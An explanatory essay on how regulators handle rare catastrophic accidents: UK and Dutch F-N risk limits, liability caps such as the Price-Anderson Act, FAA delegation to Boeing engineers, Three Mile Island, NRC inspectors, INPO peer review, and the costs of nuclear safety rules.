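In Britain, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where several hazardous installations stood close to people's homes. Parliament discussed the risk, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that a limit with this origin may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

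The Dutch limit for a hazardous facility was 0.001/*N*² per year. HSE gives only one point, so the table extends it with a slope of −1 for comparison.

| Deaths in one accident | British limit, extended | Dutch limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 years | 1 in 2.5 million years |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in a billion years |

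At 50 deaths, the Dutch limit is 500 times stricter than the British one, but neither country applied its limit rigidly. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical hazards, notes a policy of not enforcing improvements when the only concern is the number of people an accident could kill at once, though companies should make the cheap ones voluntarily. The Dutch limit was a non-binding guide value, and local authorities could accept a higher risk if they gave reasons.

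The Netherlands has since moved away from the F-N curve. An evaluation found that the curve did not fit how officials and residents thought about risk, according to Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing for local authorities. Planners now work with "attention areas", where a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud could kill people indoors. The infrastructure ministry told parliament in its *Gezondheid en milieu* (2023) that the areas would take effect in January 2024, although it considered the older policy a success. The areas are meant to get planners to consider safety while they can still change where a building goes.

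The Dutch never treated large accidents consistently. *How safe is safe enough?* points out that the limits for industry gave extra weight to accidents with high death tolls, while the cost-benefit analyses for flood defences gave each death the same weight, however many people died. The extra weight was therefore missing for floods, where it would have mattered most, because a flood could kill far more people in the Netherlands than most chemical plants could.

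### Reasons to give large accidents extra weight

A very large accident can destroy the hospitals, food supplies and local government that survivors need, causing many further deaths that a smaller accident would not. The estimate of *N* should include these deaths. If B's accident led to a further million deaths from hunger and disease, B would kill 200 people a year on average and be worse than A even on the neutral line.

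The lost chance to correct mistakes matters for a similar reason. If investigators learn enough from A's yearly accidents to halve its death rate every 20 years, A will kill about 2,800 people over the next century. B's operators have no accident to learn from, so if its risk stays the same, its expected death toll over that century is 10,000.

B's average is also as hard to check as a meltdown rate. Even if its accident were ten times more frequent than estimated, a century without one would still be 90 per cent likely. The largest accidents can therefore account for most of an average without appearing in the record. Suppose each tenfold increase in deaths makes accidents of at least that size only about three times rarer. Accidents within a factor of ten of the largest possible death toll then cause roughly two-thirds of all expected deaths, and anyone who calculates the average from a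 few decades of smaller accidents will leave those deaths out.

Even a correct count of deaths can miss whether the harm is irreversible. Britain's Health and Safety Executive shifts towards stricter measures as uncertainty grows, particularly when the harm could be irreversible or affect future generations. It also believes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are. This view is easiest to accept for the most extreme harms. Humanity could rebuild after each of a hundred accidents that killed 1 per cent of people, given time to recover in between, but not after one accident that killed everyone.

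### The case against a formula

A moral objection to giving large accidents extra weight is that it can lead to more deaths overall. A regulator may be able to afford to prevent either 100 expected deaths a year in small accidents or 50 in large ones. If it chooses the large accidents because they are large, 50 more people will die each year on average, and their families could reasonably ask why those deaths counted for less.

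Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, criticized the usual way of giving large accidents extra weight, which is to treat the social cost of an accident as the number of deaths, *N*, raised to some power above 1. The result depends heavily on the power chosen. B is about six times worse than A if the power is 1.2, 100 times worse if it is 1.5 and 10,000 times worse if it is 2. Drawing on several empirical studies, they argued that no function of *N* is well enough justified to use, partly because people treat an accident as a signal of future trouble.

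The death toll of an accident does not always predict the response to it. In 1993, four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. According to Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the historic risk of death in such activities was low, and licensing is normally for things like explosives and nuclear installations. The public wanted licensing anyway, and it began in 1996. The Three Mile Island accident killed nobody immediately, but it still changed the priorities of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

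This shows that no simple formula describes how people react to accidents. It doesn't settle how a regulator should weigh them, because the public can overreact to one accident and ignore another.

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object to limit lines themselves, which they consider inconsistent and capable of producing unreasonable conclusions. An invented example shows how, using the British limit with a slope of −1. One plant has a single possible accident, which would kill 1,000 people and is expected once in 90,000 years. The plant fails because the limit for an accident that large is once in 100,000 years. A second plant has many possible accidents, and its FN-curve stays just below the line from one death to 1,000. It passes, although it kills nearly seven times as many people on average.

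The result also depends on where the regulator draws the boundary of a site. A site with a 1 in 3,000 chance a year of killing 50 people fails. If it were split into two neighbouring sites with a chance of 1 in 6,000 each, both would pass, but the people living beside them would be no safer. HSE tries to prevent this by assessing everything one company controls in one location as a single activity.

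Evans and Verlander would replace the line with a rule to minimise expected disutility, which is the expected loss with each size of accident weighted by how bad the regulator judges it. This removes the inconsistency, but the regulator still has to decide how much worse a million deaths are than 100. For most accidents it is probably best to count every death equally, including indirect ones, and to state how uncertain the frequency is. Giving larger accidents extra weight makes most sense when a society might not recover from them.

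### When a company cannot pay for the accident

Size also matters because it affects a company's incentives. A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent accidents even if no regulator is watching, but that reason is much weaker when the harm would exceed what the company owns.

Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. For $5 million a year it could halve that chance:

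public's saving: 0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million a year

company's saving: 0.0005 × $1 billion = $500,000 a year

The precaution is worth ten times its cost to the public, but the company would lose money on it. The company has even less reason to take precautions that make the accident smaller. Reducing the damage from $100 billion to $50 billion would save it nothing, because it would be bankrupt either way. In an essay on what AI could learn from nuclear insurance, Reddy says that beyond this point more spending on safety does not reduce the company's expected cost. That is true of precautions that limit the damage, but slightly too strong for those that make an accident rarer.

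Congress dealt with the problem in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which requires reactor owners to insure the public and caps what they can owe. According to the NRC, owners now buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the two layers together at $15.5 billion:

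$500 million + (95 × $158 million) ≈ $15.5 billion

*Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, an overview of insurance rules, describes a surcharge of up to 5 per cent on the second layer. At current rates, the surcharge adds about $750 million and brings the pool to just over $16 billion. If the damage exceeds that, Congress decides how to cover the rest.

Reddy argues that each owner has a reason to care how the others run their plants, because every owner pays for any owner's accident. The arrangement is clever, but a careless owner still has surprisingly little financial reason to be careful. That owner pays no more per reactor into the second layer than a blameless competitor does, and pays the same whether the damage is $20 billion or $200 billion. An owner probably worries more about losing the reactor than about these payments.

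The American pool is also small compared with the cost of a bad accident. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of Fukushima at about 21.5 trillion yen. Roughly 13.5 trillion of that was for compensation, decontamination and storing contaminated soil, rather than for dismantling the plant. At 150 yen to the dollar, 13.5 trillion yen is $90 billion, more than five times the pool.

Airlines need much less cover. As of 2022, American rules required at least $20 million per aircraft for people and property on the ground, plus $300,000 for each of three-quarters of the passenger seats. For an airliner with 200 seats, the minimum is:

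$20 million + (150 × $300,000) = $65 million

That would cover little of the cost of a serious crash, and large airlines usually buy much more insurance. Even if a crash kills 200 people and the courts award $5 million for each, the total is $1 billion, which commercial insurers can pay. Liability can therefore give an airline much of its reason to be careful. A reactor owner will never pay most of the cost of the worst accident, so the regulator has to require precautions that the owner would have no financial reason to take.

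### What the worst accidents have done

On 27 March 1977 two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. It is still the deadliest aviation accident. The attacks of 11 September 2001, which used airliners as weapons, killed more people, but no aviation accident has come close to a thousand deaths.

The tolls of other disasters depend much more on what one counts.

| Accident | Direct or early deaths | Wider estimates | What the wider estimates include |
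|---|---|---|---|
| Banqiao dam, China, 1975 | About 26,000 | 171,000 to 230,000 | Disease and hunger after the flood |
| Bhopal, India, 1984 | About 3,000 | 15,000 or more | Later deaths from gas injuries |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 | 4,000 to 60,000 | Predicted cancers over many decades |
| Fukushima, 2011 | None from acute radiation | About 2,300 | Deaths linked to evacuation and displacement |

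The 30 people who died soon after the Chernobyl accident were mostly plant workers and firefighters. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies and governments predicted up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the roughly 600,000 people with the highest exposure. The World Health Organization estimates about 9,000 when it includes less exposed people in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. Estimates for all of Europe or the world range from about 16,000 to 60,000.

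Most of this range comes from multiplying very small risks by very large populations. If 500 million people each had an extra 1 in 50,000 chance of fatal cancer, the calculation would give 10,000 deaths. Nobody could identify these deaths in health records, because about 100 million of the same people would die of cancer anyway. Scientists also disagree about whether such small doses cause cancer at the assumed rate.

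Japan's government has accepted that radiation from the Fukushima accident caused one worker's death from lung cancer. One calculation put eventual cancer deaths at about 130, with a range of 15 to 1,100. Fukushima Prefecture attributes more than 2,300 deaths to the disaster's aftermath, many of them old people who had to leave hospitals and care homes in a hurry. This count includes people displaced by the earthquake and tsunami, so the nuclear accident didn't cause all of these deaths. Even so, the evacuation probably killed more people than the radiation did, although the radiation would have done more harm if everyone had stayed.

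The Banqiao dam failure killed more people than Chernobyl on almost any like-for-like comparison, so the death tolls so far can't justify stricter rules for reactors than for large dams. There are two other reasonable arguments for stricter reactor rules, but both also apply to dams. The first is that a few accidents are weak evidence of how bad the worst one could be. At Fukushima, for instance, the wind carried most of the radioactive material out to sea. Similarly, most dams have never failed, and some have far more people living downstream than Banqiao did. The second argument is that the death tolls are low because regulation is strict.

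A better reason to treat reactors differently is that an accident can make land unusable for years. Survivors of a flood can usually return and rebuild, but Chernobyl and Fukushima forced several hundred thousand people to move, and parts of both areas remain closed. If governments regulate reactors strictly because of the size of the worst accident, they may be responding more to lost land, financial losses and fear than to deaths, although the NRC's safety goals cover only deaths.

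Reactors are therefore a weaker example of the premise than their reputation suggests. Chernobyl probably killed thousands of people, but slowly, and nobody can trace most of those deaths to the accident. Dams fit the premise better. Engineers designed the Banqiao dam for a flood expected once in 1,000 years, and the storm of August 1975 caused a larger one. The British limit, extended with a slope of −1, would allow an accident that kills 26,000 people only once in 2.6 million years. HSE never meant that limit for dams, but a gap this large suggests that dams needed more analysis in advance, not that reactors needed less.

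## Who inspects the companies

When an accident could cost more than the company responsible can pay, the public depends on someone checking that the company has taken precautions. But the people who know most about an airliner or a reactor usually work for the company that built it or runs it. The FAA deals with this by letting some of a manufacturer's engineers approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf. At American nuclear plants, government inspectors work on site all year, and an industry body sends experts from rival plants.

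### Engineers who check their own employer

Before the FAA approves a new jet engine, testers fire birds into it from a cannon while it runs at high speed. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer 2009) uses this test to show why the regulator can't work alone. The test speed was 200 knots, but critics wanted 250 because airliners may fly that fast at low altitude. The FAA replied that a faster bird can put less stress on the fan blade, because the blade cuts off a smaller slice of the bird. The pilots' union doubted that anyone had proved this. Settling the argument requires knowing how that particular blade breaks, and the people who know are mostly those who designed it.

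The FAA deputises engineers on the manufacturer's payroll, called designees, to oversee tests and judge whether the results meet the rules. They usually have 15 to 20 years' experience. In 1980 the FAA had about three designees for each of its own certification staff, and by 1992 it had eleven. Congress's auditors estimated in 1993 that designees did 90 to 95 per cent of the work. The FAA was supposed to keep the most important decisions for itself, but an internal review found that its staff didn't understand the Boeing 747-400's flight management system well enough to contribute much to the test requirements.

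Downer concludes that the FAA mostly judges the people who build aircraft, because it can't judge the aircraft. Its staff talk to engineers constantly and learn who is careful and who cuts corners. If respected engineers have serious doubts about a design, the FAA will probably hear of it. Every engineer Downer quotes on the subject thinks there is no better way, even though this one sounds alarmingly informal. It is hard to see how a government could employ a second set of engineers who know each new aircraft as well as the people who build it.

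Designees have a conflict of interest. Official reviews have repeatedly played it down, arguing that manufacturers also want safe aircraft because crashes reduce sales. Downer finds this argument credible but incomplete. A manufacturer's survival can depend on one new model, which gives it a strong reason to avoid delay, and an engineer who helped design a system is rarely its most impartial judge. If manufacturers' own interests were enough to ensure safety, FAA approval would be unnecessary.

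Judging people also works only if the regulator chooses them, and from 2009 the FAA did less of the choosing. It moved large manufacturers to Organization Designation Authorization, under which it authorises a unit inside the company and the company picks the unit's members. In a 2016 Boeing survey, which the House transportation committee later published, 39 per cent of the unit's members who replied said they perceived undue pressure. The FAA had already delegated the technical work because it lacked the knowledge to do it. With this change it also delegated much of the judgement about people, which it could have done itself.

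### What Congress changed in 2020

After the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress kept delegation but tried to restore some of the FAA's control over it. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, the FAA must approve each new member of a manufacturer's unit and assign its own staff as advisers. Managers who interfere with a member's work face civil penalties, and members may speak to the FAA directly.

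The Act also addresses errors in Boeing's analysis. A manufacturer must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate findings about critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how people will respond. Manufacturers must also adopt a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing hazards. The FAA took until 2024 to write that rule and gave companies three more years to comply.

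An expert panel created by the Act reported on Boeing in February 2024. It found that the company had made it harder to retaliate against unit members, but that managers could still influence the members' pay and layoff ranking. Probably no law could remove this influence completely while the manufacturer remains their employer.

The FAA's aviation safety office now also assesses its own safety culture every year. The National Academies note that other industries, especially nuclear power, have begun to study how a regulator's culture affects the companies it oversees.

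### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX that had just left Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening where some airlines want an extra exit. Nobody was sitting next to the hole, and CBS News reported that eight of the 177 people on board suffered minor injuries.

Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to reach damaged rivets, and somebody closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place. According to Michigan Public (2025), any one of the bolts could have prevented the accident, and investigators never learned who closed the plug. Boeing allowed only certain technicians to do this job, and none of them was at work at the time. Nobody recorded the work. The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* explains that quality inspectors rely on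 such records to know what to check, so they never looked at the plug.

The NTSB blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and said ineffective FAA oversight had contributed. The problems were chronic, and both Boeing and the FAA knew about them (Broderick, in *Alaska Flight 1282 Probe Spotlights Boeing And FAA Shortcomings*). The head of the FAA told senators later that year that the agency had been too hands-off and spent too much time auditing paperwork.

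Before this accident, the FAA had already stopped delegating the relevant decision to Boeing. Since 2019 its own staff had issued the airworthiness certificate for each new MAX, including this one. They couldn't see the missing bolts behind a finished cabin wall, and Boeing had no record that would have prompted them to check. Independence does little to help an inspector who sees only what the company wrote down. An inspector who spent every day in the factory would have had a better chance of noticing that workers were opening door plugs without recording it.

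### Three Mile Island, step by step

The American nuclear industry had a similar argument 45 years earlier, after the accident at Three Mile Island. A 2019 history, *Three Mile Island*, calls the accident the most important single event in the first fifty years of American nuclear regulation.

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. Steam generators carry heat away from the reactor's cooling water, so that water grew hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, and within about eight seconds the control rods had shut the reactor down. Backup pumps started, but someone had left two valves closed after a test, so no water reached the steam generators for eight minutes.

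The relief valve should have closed after a few seconds, but it stuck open. A light in the control room went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut, but the light showed only whether the control system had sent the signal to close it. Cooling water poured out through the valve for the next two hours and twenty minutes, until more than a third of it had gone.

Emergency pumps came on automatically after two minutes and began to replace the lost water. If the operators had left them running, the plant would probably have suffered little damage. But no instrument showed the water level in the reactor itself, so the operators watched the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank that normally holds a cushion of steam. Steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water up into the tank, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had been trained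 never to let the tank fill up, because pressure is hard to control without the cushion, so they cut the emergency water back sharply. More than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes, which probably made it harder for them to work out what was happening.

After about an hour, the main cooling pumps began to shake because they were pumping a mixture of water and steam, and the operators switched them off to prevent damage. The top of the core was soon dry. At 6.22 someone closed a second valve behind the stuck one, which stopped the leak, but the operators did not restore a steady flow of water until the evening. About half the core had melted. Engineers discovered this only years later, after they lowered cameras into the vessel.

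The similar event at the Davis-Besse plant in September 1977 had shown how operators would misread such a leak. In February 1978 an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. He proposed new instructions for operators. Another department worried that the instructions might cause a different problem and asked for a second opinion. The matter was still unresolved when the accident happened 13 months after his warning. An official at the NRC had also noticed the danger, but the NRC didn't tell the utilities either.

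President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The American Institute of Physics reported at the time that the commission had concluded the main causes were "people-related problems and not equipment problems". The commission did not blame only the operators. It found that key emergency procedures were inadequate, and that both the manufacturer and the NRC had disregarded earlier warnings that operators needed clearer instructions. The companies involved had failed to gather enough information about safety problems, to analyse it or to act on it, and the commission saw a similar failure inside the NRC.

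The commission also thought the rules had become part of the problem, because there were so many that companies concentrated on complying with them and assumed a plant that complied was safe. It urged the industry to set higher standards of its own and to review experience from every plant.

Devanney's *TMI Lessons* recounts that the owner of Three Mile Island claimed four billion dollars from the NRC for failing to pass on what had happened at Davis-Besse. The NRC rejected the claim, and the owner sued and lost. An American regulator that knows about a danger has a duty to the public to share that information, but as a result of this case, a company can't easily make it pay for failing to do so.

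### Inspectors on site

Congress had authorised the NRC in 1977 to station inspectors at plants, and after the accident the NRC placed them at every site. At least two resident inspectors now live near each plant and work only there. They can go almost anywhere in the plant without an escort. They watch the control room, follow maintenance crews and read the plant's internal reports of faults. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices also visit to examine particular subjects, and the NRC publishes the results.

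A resident inspector can notice things that don't appear in paperwork, such as the habits of a night shift. But an inspector who spends years among the same people may come to see the plant as they do, so the NRC reassigns residents after at most seven years.

Even so, resident inspectors can miss a great deal. They were at Davis-Besse during the years when acid was eating through the reactor's lid. The NRC inspected the plant less closely because it regarded the owner as a good performer. In both industries, a regulator that judges people instead of machines can keep trusting a company after its conduct has worsened.

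### INPO

Within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident, the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. INPO collects fault reports from its members, works out which ones matter to other plants, and tells all the members. It was meant to stop warnings from getting stuck in one company's files again.

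INPO also inspects each plant roughly every two years, sending a team for about two weeks. Some team members work for INPO, and others are on loan from other companies, where they do the same jobs as the people they inspect. A visiting shift supervisor knows the shortcuts that a tired crew takes, probably better than a government inspector does. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, calls the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

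INPO then gives the plant a confidential rating from 1, the best, to 5. The industry's chief executives hear one another's ratings at an annual meeting, and those with bad ratings have to explain them to their peers. A bad rating also costs money, because the utilities' own insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, uses INPO's work when it sets premiums.

Insurance can make a company careless, since the insurer will pay for the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists ways insurers try to counter this, such as monitoring their customers, charging riskier ones more and refusing to cover those that ignore good practice. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a stake in the subject.) INPO has experts the nuclear insurer would struggle to hire, and it uses them to give the insurer much of the information it needs to do these things.

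INPO cannot fine a company or shut down a plant. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania privately for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators were sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to close. The following January INPO's president wrote to the owner's board that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and the company's two top executives soon left. The letter was powerful partly because the plant was already closed and losing money, and the owner needed the NRC's permission to restart it.

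It is hard to say how much safer INPO has made reactors. Camacho cites 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. That is good evidence about reliability, and operators of a reliable plant face fewer emergencies in which to make mistakes. The United States has had no meltdown since 1979, but meltdowns are too rare for that to prove much. The NRC also tightened its rules in the same period, so nobody can credit INPO with all the improvement.

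### Does one accident threaten everyone?

Nuclear operators in the United States help each other and pay the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to find fault with them, which competing companies don't normally do. The usual explanation is that one bad reactor accident can ruin them all. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the operators "hostages of each other" in a 1994 book on INPO.

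An accident at one nuclear plant can harm the owners of others. After Three Mile Island, the NRC issued no operating licences for almost a year and then required changes at every plant. The undamaged reactor at the same site stayed shut until 1985. The Fukushima accident destroyed four of Japan's 54 reactors, but none of the others ran for almost two years from September 2013. Germany closed all of its reactors, though they had nothing to do with the accident. American owners would also have to share the cost of compensating victims of an accident at any of their plants.

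Airlines can try to win passengers from their rivals after a crash. When several crashes in the 1970s and 1980s gave the DC-10 a bad name, TWA took out full-page advertisements to say that it didn't own any, and American Airlines promised Boeings on certain routes. According to Downer, the DC-10's manufacturer never recovered and eventually had to merge with Boeing. A nuclear utility can hardly take advantage of a rival's accident in this way, because most people don't choose which reactor their electricity comes from, and a government that loses confidence in nuclear power can close every reactor.

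An accident at one airline can hurt others that fly the same aircraft. The grounding of the 737 MAX affected every airline that had bought it, however well they trained their pilots. But this gives airlines a reason to put pressure on Boeing rather than on each other.

Yet airlines cooperate a lot. They pool flight data, and since 2003 their trade association, IATA, has run an audit that airlines must now pass to remain members. So companies will share information about dangers even when a disaster at one would not ruin the others, perhaps because sharing takes little effort and the law protects them. Letting a competitor's staff spend two weeks looking for mistakes is a much bigger concession, and fear of a shared disaster probably explains why only the nuclear companies go that far.

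The fear may be weaker among newcomers. Camacho reports that in April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs belonged to INPO's scheme for suppliers, although another hoped to join. An adviser to one of them said it was too early to commit, since INPO's methods might not suit small reactors and the NRC hadn't settled its own rules for them. That is a fair point, but a start-up with no operating plants also has much less to lose than a utility with twenty, and an accident at its prototype could cost that utility a great deal of money.

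### When voluntary schemes work

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) compare the two industries in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* and draw four lessons from each. They find that industry groups have been key to making both industries safer, and that such groups can be useful without overburdening companies. They make five recommendations to industry groups and two to national regulators, so they evidently don't expect companies to manage on their own.

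Mills, in *The Promise of Collaborative Voluntary Partnerships*, studied three of the FAA's voluntary programmes with airlines and judged them worthwhile as an addition to ordinary regulation, but not as a replacement for it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that aviation and nuclear power changed once companies saw that their survival depended on safety, and that without enforcement, voluntary codes let firms look safe while changing little. Peach Bottom supports this argument, because one closure order achieved more there than years of expert criticism.

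This makes the NRC's plan to inspect plants less often look risky. Nieh has justified the plan partly by the strength of the industry's own safety culture. INPO may well be the better inspector, but some of its influence comes from the NRC's power to shut a plant, and the NRC can use that power sensibly only if it knows what is happening at the plant.

### The case against secret ratings

People who live near a reactor can't find out whether INPO rated it 1 or 4. In the 1980s a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the NRC to release reports that INPO had given the agency voluntarily. After eight years of litigation, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the government may withhold information a company supplies voluntarily if the company doesn't normally publish it.

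The objection is that secrecy protects companies and harms the people who bear the risk. The ratings would be about the best evidence residents could have when deciding whether to oppose a licence extension or move away. Secrecy also makes it hard for outside researchers to check whether plants with poor ratings have more dangerous faults, so the public has to take INPO's competence largely on trust.

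INPO's defenders reply that the ratings are honest only because they are secret. If they were public, a bad one could lower a company's share price and be cited in lawsuits. Plant staff would say less to the visiting team, and executives would fight over every grade. Pilots who report their own mistakes to NASA are protected for the same reason. The public can also read the NRC's own inspection findings, and the NRC can read INPO's evaluations of individual plants.

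The case for confidentiality is convincing for what an operator tells a visiting colleague, but less so for the plant's final rating. NASA publishes what pilots tell it, and INPO could similarly publish each plant's rating after, say, ten years. By then publication would do the company little harm, and researchers could compare the rating with what had since happened at the plant.

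## What precaution costs, and the case for regulating reactors like aircraft

Electricity customers end up paying for resident inspectors, peer reviews and spare generators. That is reasonable if the precautions cost less than the harm they prevent, as the argument from the worst accident assumes. Critics of nuclear regulation think they often cost more. They also argue that if strict rules stop companies from building reactors, companies don't learn to build better ones, and power stations go on burning coal and gas.

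### Trial without error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that learning from mistakes usually makes people safer than trying to prevent every mistake. He had already applied the idea to reactors in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter dated four days after the Three Mile Island accident began. In it he attacked the demand that a technology be guaranteed not to go wrong before anyone tries it.

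Engineers find many of a machine's faults only by using it. First models are rarely reliable, and later ones improve as engineers gain experience. With fewer trials, they have fewer mistakes to learn from, so more faults remain. Wildavsky was certain that the steam engine would never have been allowed if proof of safety had been required.

Such proof is also expensive, because analysts have to rule out an endless list of hypothetical accidents. Wildavsky called this effort anticipation. He contrasted it with resilience, the capacity to deal with trouble after it arrives, which depends on having spare money and alternatives. He wanted a country to use several energy sources so that it could cope if one failed, and he would have limited nuclear power if it had looked likely to dominate.

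He also objected to "conservative" assumptions. He argued that a risk assessment already accounts for how bad each outcome would be, so a regulator who then errs on the side of caution counts that severity twice. His argument would hold if the estimated probabilities were as likely to be too high as too low. But Ord and colleagues showed that estimates of very small probabilities are mostly too low when they are wrong, so some correction is reasonable.

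Steam engines suited trial and error because most boiler explosions killed only a few people, and engineers had plenty of wrecks to study. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm in advance, so he and Rasmussen disagreed mainly about whether reactors were such a case. The Three Mile Island accident partly supports Wildavsky, since the industry learned a great deal from it and hardly anyone was hurt. But the harm was small partly because engineers had anticipated an accident and put the reactor inside a containment building.

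### Making mistakes affordable

In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) turned this combination into a method. They studied how American regulators had handled nuclear power, toxic chemicals and three other hazards. They expected to find that regulators had handled them badly, but found "a surprisingly intelligent process".

They advise limiting the damage a mistake could do, then proceeding by trial and error. Regulators should start with strict precautions, test for the worst possibilities, and watch early experience closely. They can then relax the precautions if the danger proves smaller than feared, or tighten them if it proves larger.

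Their best example is splicing genes from one organism into another. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the American medical research agency, banned six types of experiment and required containment for the rest, with stricter rules for riskier work. Scientists then tested some of the worst cases they could think of. As the results came in and thousands of experiments passed without known harm, the agency loosened its rules four times between 1978 and 1982.

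Nuclear regulation began in a similar way. The first reactors were small, and they were either remote or inside containment buildings that everyone expected to hold. The largest American reactor running in the early 1960s produced 200 megawatts of electricity, but by 1966 companies were ordering reactors six times as powerful. Once the Atomic Energy Commission could no longer count on containment, it put more effort into preventing meltdowns. Morone and Woodhouse think this made the argument about safety endless, because someone could always suggest another way for the core to melt.

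A limit on reactor size, which they mention as an option, would have reduced the harm from mistakes. Reducing that harm is also the best argument for the small reactors that companies now want to build. But someone still has to show that the worst release from a small reactor is small, and several reactors on one site could fail together, as they did at Fukushima.

### What American reactors cost

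Reactors took more labour to build as the rules grew. Morone and Woodhouse cite government studies that put the labour at about 3.5 hours per kilowatt of capacity for plants due to open in the early 1970s, and projected 8.5 hours for the early 1980s and 13 to 18 by the middle of that decade. For a 1,000-megawatt plant, that is a rise from about 3.5 million hours to at least 13 million. Morone and Woodhouse attribute only part of the increase to design changes meant to make accidents rarer.

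Later research also attributes part of the rise in costs to regulation. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) found that more than half of the rise in American reactor costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as supervising labour. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. The effects of supervision and safety rules are hard to separate, though, because a regulator who demands more records also creates work for supervisors.

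In *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (2016), Jessica Lovering and two colleagues found that costs rose much more slowly in many countries than in the United States, and fell in South Korea. South Korea also regulates its reactors, but it built similar ones repeatedly.

Certifying a reactor design in advance, much as the FAA certifies an aircraft, does not guarantee cheap reactors. The NRC had certified the design of the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, but they still opened about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, and cost roughly $35 billion instead of the planned $14 billion.

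Whether a safety rule is worth its price depends on how dangerous the reactor was without it. Suppose a rule adds $2 billion to the cost of a reactor that will run for 60 years, and makes a meltdown costing $100 billion ten times less likely. Ignoring interest, the rule saves:

- from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 10,000: 0.0009 × $100 billion × 60 = $5.4 billion
- from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 100,000: 0.00009 × $100 billion × 60 = $540 million

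The rule is well worth its cost for the more dangerous reactor, but for the safer one it costs nearly four times what it saves. The American operating record is consistent with both starting points, so it can't settle which is right.

Morone and Woodhouse reproduce a list of what various precautions cost per life saved. Seat belts cost $80,000, highway safety programmes $140,000 and reactor containment buildings $4 million. Hydrogen recombiners, which remove hydrogen from a damaged reactor's containment, are the most expensive at $3 billion. On these figures, the money that saves one life with recombiners would save more than 20,000 through highway safety programmes.

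Such a list counts only lives, so it undervalues a containment building, which also protects land and property. The list also depends on how often analysts think accidents will happen. The NRC dropped its requirement for hydrogen recombiners in 2003 because they worked too slowly to handle the hydrogen from a meltdown. They were probably a waste of money, but the hydrogen was a real danger, and in 2011 it wrecked three buildings at Fukushima.

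### Deaths from other ways of making electricity

The strongest argument against costly nuclear rules is about the sources of electricity people use instead. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, a research website, has compiled estimates of deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity. A large reactor produces about eight terawatt-hours a year.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Deaths from a large reactor's yearly output |
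|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 | About 200 |
| Gas | 2.8 | About 22 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 | About 10 |
| Wind | 0.04 | Fewer than 1 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | Fewer than 1 |

The nuclear figure uses a very low estimate for Chernobyl, fewer than 500 deaths. But the world's reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so even 60,000 deaths, the highest estimate given earlier, would raise the rate only to about 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour. To match gas, reactors would need to have killed 280,000 people, and to match coal, nearly 2.5 million. The coal figure comes from European plants and relies on models of air pollution, but the order would be the same even if that figure were several times too high.

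A rule that leads a country to build a coal plant instead of a reactor will almost certainly kill more people than it saves. That argument doesn't hold if the country builds wind turbines instead, or if high interest rates or bad management would have stopped the reactor anyway.

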